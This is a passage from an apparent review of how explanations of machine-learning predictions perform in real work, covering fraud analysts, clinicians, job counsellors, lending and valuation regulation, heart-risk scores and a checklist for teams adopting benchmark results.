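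This is good evidence against using such metrics instead of asking people whether an explanation is clear. It is weaker evidence about usefulness, because the researchers compared the metrics with clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Even a metric that predicted confidence might not be desirable, since confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this combination risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. That is plausible, but they did not report whether the more confident participants followed wrong scores more often. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, greater confidence had no visible effect on decisions. It could matter more in a workplace where confident analysts are less likely to ask for a second opinion or more likely to persuade colleagues.

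### How far the fraud results extend

The first two studies used the same three analysts, the only ones available for this work. The results describe that team well but may not apply to others. Both studies presented the conditions in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have influenced the comparisons. The third study varied the explanations at random, but it included only five professionals, too few for a separate conclusion about experts. It also combined fraud with unrelated tasks, and for each of its five datasets, at most 38% of the participants reported knowing the subject.

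The sessions also differed from ordinary work. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was much less stressful than work because there were fewer transactions to review in the time available. At work, analysts receive regular feedback on their mistakes, and managers change priorities during busy periods such as Black Friday. With months of feedback, analysts might learn which explanations to trust. All three studies relied on Feedzai's systems or staff and tested only feature attributions, so they provide little evidence about counterfactuals or interpretable models in the same job.

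There is also a theoretical reason to expect small effects. A feature attribution is calculated from the case and the model's prediction, so it adds no new facts about the purchase. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has both would gain nothing from it:

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}$$

Here $R$ is the best average result that someone could achieve with the information listed, $X$ is the features, $\hat Y$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation. An explanation can still help people by drawing their attention to a detail they would have missed, but it cannot help them do better than someone who made perfect use of the data.

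Guo and colleagues recommend estimating that limit before running an experiment by measuring how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the features than without them. The fraud studies did not do this. Their cases were ones that a model with 111 features was unsure about, so the data may have contained little more for an explanation to reveal.

### Professionals whom explanations helped or misled

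*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* describes the clearest case of explanations helping professionals. Siemens factory workers looked for defects in pictures of electronic products. They all saw the same AI scores, and some also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and faultless products, averaged 88.6% with the scores alone and 96.3% with the heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps overruled 97% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86% for the others, and took no longer than they did.

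The same paper reports a smaller gain for 113 radiologists who looked for lung lesions on X-rays, from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists with heatmaps did better overall because they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of its wrong ones, 51% compared with 58% for those without heatmaps. They raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions. Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy without making experts better at catching an AI's mistakes.

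Lending is closer to fraud detection because it also uses customer records. *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Human evaluators achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone, but only when they had both extensive information about applicants and explanations of the machine's predictions. The explanations seem to have prompted evaluators to connect the highlighted features with others they had overlooked.

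In a field experiment reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan evaluators improved decisions when they overruled the algorithm mainly in cases where its reasons seemed to contradict one another. Overruling it too often made decisions worse. In both lending examples, explanations appear to have helped by giving people a reason to recheck particular cases.

Other positive results do not isolate the effect of explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first unaided and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the prediction alone might have produced the same gain.

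In another workplace experiment, explanations made decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied 156 counsellors at six job centres in an EU country. The counsellors used a model to assess whether newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a year or more, and the researchers later checked who had. Counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest.

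The analysis covered 5,728 assessments in which the model predicted a high risk. SHAP lowered the share of correct final assessments by about 3.5 percentage points, and by a further 10.4 points when its list included a college education. The counsellors seemed to believe that a degree protected people from long unemployment, whereas the model associated it with a higher risk. Most of the further drop came from cases where they overruled the model. When they kept its assessment, seeing the degree on the list made them more confident.

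The size of the effect is uncertain. Wan and colleagues assigned six whole job centres to the two conditions, so differences between the centres could account for part of it. The pandemic began during the experiment, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and may have made the counsellors' usual expectations about graduates less reliable. The counsellors received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not learn whether they or the model had been right about graduates.

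## What real lending, home valuation and cardiac risk systems do differently

Lenders, mortgage companies, doctors, job centres and fraud teams act on a model's predictions, but nobody acts on a prediction for a row in the Adult income or Cleveland heart disease dataset. Working systems therefore differ from the benchmark datasets in whom they cover, what they predict, what harm a mistake can do and what the organization owes the person affected.

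### From an income survey to a loan decision

Researchers who treat Adult's income label as a decision usually have lending in mind. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and income only partly predicts that.

| | Adult | A lender's credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | compare prediction methods | decide whether to lend, and at what rate |
| People | American workers in 1994 | everyone who applies to this lender |
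| Features | survey answers | credit history, debts and income known on the day of application |
| Label | income above $50,000 | missed payments over the following months or years |
| Cost of an error | none | an unpaid loan, or a reliable person left without credit |
| User | a researcher | an automatic system or a loan officer |
| Explanation owed | none | specific reasons for a refusal |

The costs determine how risky an applicant a lender can accept. Suppose a lender earns \$1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses \$6,000 on one that the customer doesn't. With a probability $p$ of default, lending pays if

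$$(1-p) \times 1{,}000 > p \times 6{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 14.3\%$$

This lender needs reliable probabilities around 14%. Accuracy on the Adult dataset usually measures only whether predictions fall on the right side of 50%, so a model could score well on it and still be useless for pricing loans.

### Repayment records exist only for approved loans

The Adult dataset has an income for every person in it, but a lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a study of bail, where courts likewise observe only what released defendants do.

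In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them have no steady job. A loan officer asks those 200 about their savings and approves only the ones who have some. The officer does not record the answers.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Would default if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 800 | 800 | 96 (12%) |
| No steady job, has savings | 100 | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| No steady job, no savings | 100 | 0 | 50 (50%) |

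In the lender's records of 900 loans, 10% of borrowers without a steady job defaulted, compared with 12% of the rest. A model trained on these records therefore predicts a slightly lower risk for people without a steady job. If the lender had approved all 200 applicants without a steady job, 30% of them would have defaulted.

This error also makes the explanation wrong. If the model uses only employment, the Shapley value for lacking a steady job is the 10% prediction minus the average prediction of 11.8%, or −1.8 points. If the model had been trained on outcomes for all 1,000 applicants, the value would have been 30% minus 15.6%, or +14.4 points. The first value has the wrong sign, as happened with the reversed heart disease labels, but here no codebook or earlier study could correct it, because the missing outcomes never happened.

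Suppose the model replaces the officer. It estimates a 10% risk for all 200 people, well under the 14.3% limit, and approves them. The lender expects to make $60,000 on these loans but loses $220,000. Testing the model on held-back loans would not have revealed the problem, because the officer had screened those loans too. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma had a similar cause.

A lender that bases its decisions only on recorded facts faces a different problem. If it has never lent to anyone under 20, its data on older borrowers may be sound, but any prediction for a 19-year-old is extrapolation, and the explanation of that prediction will look as certain as any other.

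The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the people whom the lender would normally refuse. In the example, lending to 20 of the 100 applicants with neither job nor savings would lose about $50,000, so lenders hesitate. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for organizations where many people decide similar, randomly assigned cases. Researchers start with the cases that the most lenient decision-makers approved, whose outcomes are known. They use the model to reject the riskiest of those until the approval rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker, then compare the two failure rates. This works only if some decision-makers are lenient enough, and it can't measure how applicants whom everyone refuses would have turned out.

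### The reasons that American lenders must give

When an American lender refuses a consumer credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rulebook, Regulation B, require it to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

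These reasons give less information than most explanations in research papers. According to the commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also doesn't have to say what change would have secured the loan. The bank in Wachter and colleagues' example names the income it would have accepted, which is more than American law requires.

On accuracy the commentary is stricter. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered. That favours marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing the main reasons for a scored application. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented case:

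| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 25 | 28 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on credit history when compared with all applicants (20 points, versus 10 on debts), but furthest behind on debts when compared with those who just passed (13 points, versus 10 on credit history). A notice based on either comparison would be acceptable. A lender that uses SHAP to write its notices makes the same choice when it selects background rows, and should make it in advance and record it.

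In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to understand. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists no change to that duty among the changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The three it lists are dropping the "effects test", narrowing the ban on discouraging applicants and restricting special-purpose credit programmes.

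Under the effects test, a lending rule could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group much more than others, even if the lender intended no discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the new position contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The change matters for explanations because each notice describes only one refusal. "Length of employment" may be an accurate reason for refusing each of a thousand women, but none of their notices would show that the factor excludes women more often than men. Detecting that requires data on all applicants, which federal credit rules now give lenders less reason to examine.

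The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained a rental record. If it came from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and the borrower can get a copy and dispute errors. If it came directly from a landlord, the borrower can only ask what kind of information it was.

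Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks there must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). For someone whose file contains another person's unpaid bill, seeing the data may be more useful than any feature attribution, because even a faithful explanation of the decision would repeat the error.

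### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

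The listed uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The credit scoring entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The list has no entry for home valuation. A cardiac risk calculator may count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 does not cover that separate category. Of the three tasks, only lending clearly falls under the Article 86 right.

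The right in Article 86 of the AI Act will probably have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone Article 86 when it delayed other provisions this summer. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to recital 40 of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

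Many lenders may still be exempt after that date. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private bank that leaves an older scoring model unchanged could keep using it without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

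Such a bank still has duties under other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, Europe's main consumer organization, describes the leading case. A company refused an Austrian woman a cheap phone contract because an algorithm had classified her as unable to pay, and when she asked why, the scoring firm cited trade secrets. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

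Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC interprets it to mean that the data protection rules take precedence where they apply. Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a human takes part.

Borrowers also have a newer right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced by Lawplayer. If a creditworthiness check involved automated processing, the consumer can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). This right is likely to matter to most European borrowers sooner than the better-known one in the AI Act.

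BEUC wants explanations to give people enough information to recognize a breach of their rights and complain. Faithfulness and stability scores don't measure this. A researcher could test it by showing people explanations of both lawful and unlawful decisions and counting how many of the unlawful ones they identify.

### Valuing homes while prices move

An automated valuation model estimates what a property would sell for. Mortgage lenders use such models to check that a home is worth enough to secure a loan.

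| | California and Ames tables | Automated valuation model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | compare prediction methods | set a safe loan amount or check an appraisal |
| Homes | California districts in 1990; homes sold in Ames from 2006 to 2010 | any home that someone wants to finance, including ones not for sale |
| Features | a fixed set of columns | property records and recent sales nearby, which change every week |
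| Label | district median or sale price | the price today, or at a future sale |
| Cost of an error | none | a loan larger than the home's value, or a refused mortgage |
| User | a researcher | a lender, an investor or a homeowner |
| Explanation owed | none | for many US mortgages, a copy of the valuation |

Home valuation also has selective labels, since a sale price exists only for homes that sold. Homes being refinanced aren't for sale and may differ from those that are. Listed homes also have an asking price, which a valuation model could use. In 2021 the property website Zillow reported a median error of about 2% for its estimates of homes on the market and 6.9% for others. On a $400,000 home, a 6.9% error is $27,600.

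Six US federal agencies have set quality standards for automated valuation models. The standards cover mortgage originators and secondary market issuers that use a model to value a borrower's main home as security, according to Compliance Alliance's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*. These companies must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports. They must also guard against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with discrimination law. The rule took effect in October 2025, according to RegAlert's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The 2026 changes to Regulation B concern different provisions.

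None of those five standards requires an explanation of the estimate. Regulation B requires lenders to give anyone who applies for a first mortgage on a home a copy of any written valuation, and it allows a lender that refuses a loan because of a low valuation to give the insufficient value of the property as its reason. The applicant therefore learns the estimate but not how the model produced it.

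The rule does not cover companies that buy homes with their own money, as Zillow did. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes, made light repairs and resold them, so it had to predict prices several months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and lay off about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

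A hypothetical example shows how slower price growth can cause such losses. A model trained while prices rise 1.5% a month predicts that a $400,000 home will sell for about $437,000 in six months. The company pays $415,000 and expects to gain $22,000. Growth then slows to 0.5% a month, so the home sells for about $412,000, and the company loses $3,000 before repairs and fees even though prices never fell.

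An explanation made on the day of purchase would have divided the $437,000 among size, location and condition, and it could have been entirely faithful to the model. The failed assumption was about the market as a whole, which is the same for every home, so an explanation tends to include its effect in the baseline. An ordinary test on either housing dataset could not have revealed the problem, because the California data cover a single year and a random split of the Ames data puts homes from every year into both the training and test sets.

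The algorithm was probably not the only cause. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had deliberately raised its offers earlier in the year to catch up with a competitor. A company can lose money even with a reasonable model if managers add to the model's prices, so anyone investigating such a failure needs a record of the final offers as well as the model's estimates.

### Ten-year heart risk

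Doctors deciding on preventive treatment need an estimate of future illness, which a model trained on the Cleveland table cannot give. In the United States they can use PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association, and in England they use QRISK3.

| | Cleveland heart table | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | estimate what an angiogram would show | decide who should get preventive treatment |
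| People | 303 patients already under investigation | adults aged 30 to 79 with no known cardiovascular disease |
| Features | symptoms, an exercise test, a scan and an X-ray | age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, smoking, diabetes and current medication |
| Label | a narrowed artery today | a heart attack, stroke or heart failure within ten years |
| Cost of an error | none | a preventable illness, or years of needless pills |
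| User | a researcher | a doctor and patient together |
| Explanation owed | none | enough for the patient to make an informed choice |

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, used data on 6,612,004 people, nearly 22,000 times as many as in the Cleveland dataset. They built the equations using about half of these people and tested them on the rest, who came from 21 separate datasets. The median AUC in those datasets was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. Higher scores on the Cleveland dataset are not comparable because they measure performance on a different task.

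AUC also ignores calibration, which matters a great deal here. A risk score is calibrated if, among people whom it gives an 8% risk, about 8% fall ill. Doubling every risk from a well-calibrated score would leave the ranking of patients and the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who treats everyone with a score above 7.5% would then treat everyone whose real risk is above about 3.75%.

Khan and colleagues checked this with the calibration slope, which is 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. The median slopes were 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men. Those are good results, but the middle half of the datasets ranged from 0.81 to about 1.15, so the equations fit some health systems much better than others. One problem is not visible in the overall figures. The basic equations understated risk in people with a lot of protein in their urine, a sign of kidney damage. The slope for this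 group was 1.39, and adding the urine test brought it to 1.05.

Researchers followed PREVENT's participants for an average of 4.8 years, so its ten-year predictions rely heavily on the minority they followed for longer. Many participants were also taking risk-lowering drugs, and the equations can allow for that only roughly.

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) developed QRISK3 from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 in English general practices, and tested it on 2.67 million patients from other practices. All the practices shared one database, so this was a weaker test than using new data. Livingstone and colleagues (2021) later tested QRISK3 on a different database. An AUC-like measure was 0.865 for women and 0.834 for men, close to the original results, but the score overstated the risk for older people, many of whom die of other causes before developing cardiovascular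 disease.

Doctors use guidelines to turn these probabilities into treatment decisions. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline recommends medication for people with readings of at least 130/80 if PREVENT puts their ten-year risk at 7.5% or more. NICE, England's guideline body, recommends offering a statin at a QRISK3 score of 10% or more and tells doctors not to rule one out below that. Both thresholds are far below the 50% cutoff used to calculate accuracy on the Cleveland table.

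Both scores are published formulas, so neither needs a post-hoc explanation. A doctor can re-enter a patient's details with "smoker" changed to "non-smoker" and show how the risk falls. Patients find this kind of counterfactual explanation natural. But the new figure is the risk for people who never smoked or stopped long ago, so someone who stops tomorrow may not get the same reduction. Evidence on the effect of quitting comes from studies of people who quit, and evidence on the effect of pills comes from drug trials. Both formulas include cholesterol, although it contributed little on the Cleveland table.

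### Clinicians who saw explanations of flawed predictions

Regulators and developers often hope that an explanation will alert a doctor when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants reviewed online descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

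Each participant first judged two cases unaided and then six with an AI's predictions. The predictions for three of the six came from an ordinary model, and the other three from one that the researchers had made systematically wrong. One flawed version diagnosed pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the flawed model, the heatmaps often marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

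| What clinicians saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Flawed predictions | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Flawed predictions with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the roughly 11 points lost to the flawed predictions, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore rules out heatmaps cancelling the harm, though they may reduce it somewhat. A bad model also did about four times as much harm as an ordinary one did good, so a hospital would gain more by finding the flaw before release than by explaining the model's predictions afterwards.

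The clinicians worked online with no real patient at risk, and they had no time to learn how the model behaved. The result also doesn't transfer directly to feature attributions. A bar chart with "age 82" at the top might have exposed the pneumonia flaw more clearly than a heatmap, which can't show that the model is responding to age. But the chart might equally have looked reasonable, since pneumonia is common in old people.

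*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice either by marking the relevant area or by comparing the image with earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with comparisons. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either type did harm. But marked areas, which gave better results when the advice was right, had no advantage when it was wrong, and a study that tested only correct advice would have missed this.

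### Who uses explanations inside organizations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations and found that the main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, who used them for debugging. The people affected by a decision rarely saw an explanation. Interviewees gave several reasons, including the risk of revealing private data and the lack of explanations that showed causes. In many experiments with benchmark tables, by contrast, the intended reader is a borrower, a patient or a member of the public.

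Later evidence shows that the methods have spread, but not that they reach many more readers. In a 2024 Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of artificial intelligence in UK financial services, 72% of firms reported using feature importance and 64% Shapley values. Yet 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. Naqvi and colleagues' 2026 study was again about data scientists. The fraud and microloan studies do show that front-line staff use explanations in some workplaces.

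The benchmark experiments vary in how well they match practice. Kaur and colleagues, who asked data scientists to find planted faults in the Adult dataset, tested something close to the most common real use. Experiments in which lay people guess incomes test a use that hardly exists. The legal duties described above may change that by giving refused applicants explanations to read, but a method that suits an engineer's chart may be wrong for a notice written to satisfy a regulator.

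### Checks before relying on a benchmark result

A team that wants to use a model or explanation method because it did well on a public table should do the following with its own data and its own users:

1. Write down who will act on the output, what they could do differently because of it and what each kind of mistake costs. Choose the probability threshold and the measure of success from that, before looking at any results.
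2. Trace the label and the most important columns to their source, and compare a few totals with a publication that used the same records. Pattabhi found the heart disease errors this way.
3. Delete every feature that will not exist at the moment of decision, such as a scan that the doctor has not yet ordered or an asking price for a home that is not for sale.
4. List the people whose outcomes are missing, such as refused applicants or patients whom nobody referred. If they will be subject to the model, obtain some of their outcomes or restrict the model to people like those in the data.
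5. Test on a later period and at another site, and check calibration near the threshold for each important group.
6. Explain the same cases several times, with different random seeds and each defensible set of background rows. If the main reasons change, do not put them in a letter to a customer.
7. Train a copy of the model with a known fault, for instance one that relies on a forbidden column. See whether the explanation reveals the fault, and then whether the intended users notice it.
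8. Run a trial in which those users see the prediction alone, with the explanation, or with a placebo, and include wrong predictions on purpose. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes about 900 decisions in each group, and more if a few people make most of them.
9. Ask a lawyer what the affected person must receive, and test that document on people who resemble its readers.
10. After launch, record predictions, human changes and outcomes separately, and agree in advance on the error at which the system will stop.

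A team with little time should first check where the labels came from and who is missing from the data. These checks need no participants and little computing, and a mistake in either can reverse an explanation without changing any test score.
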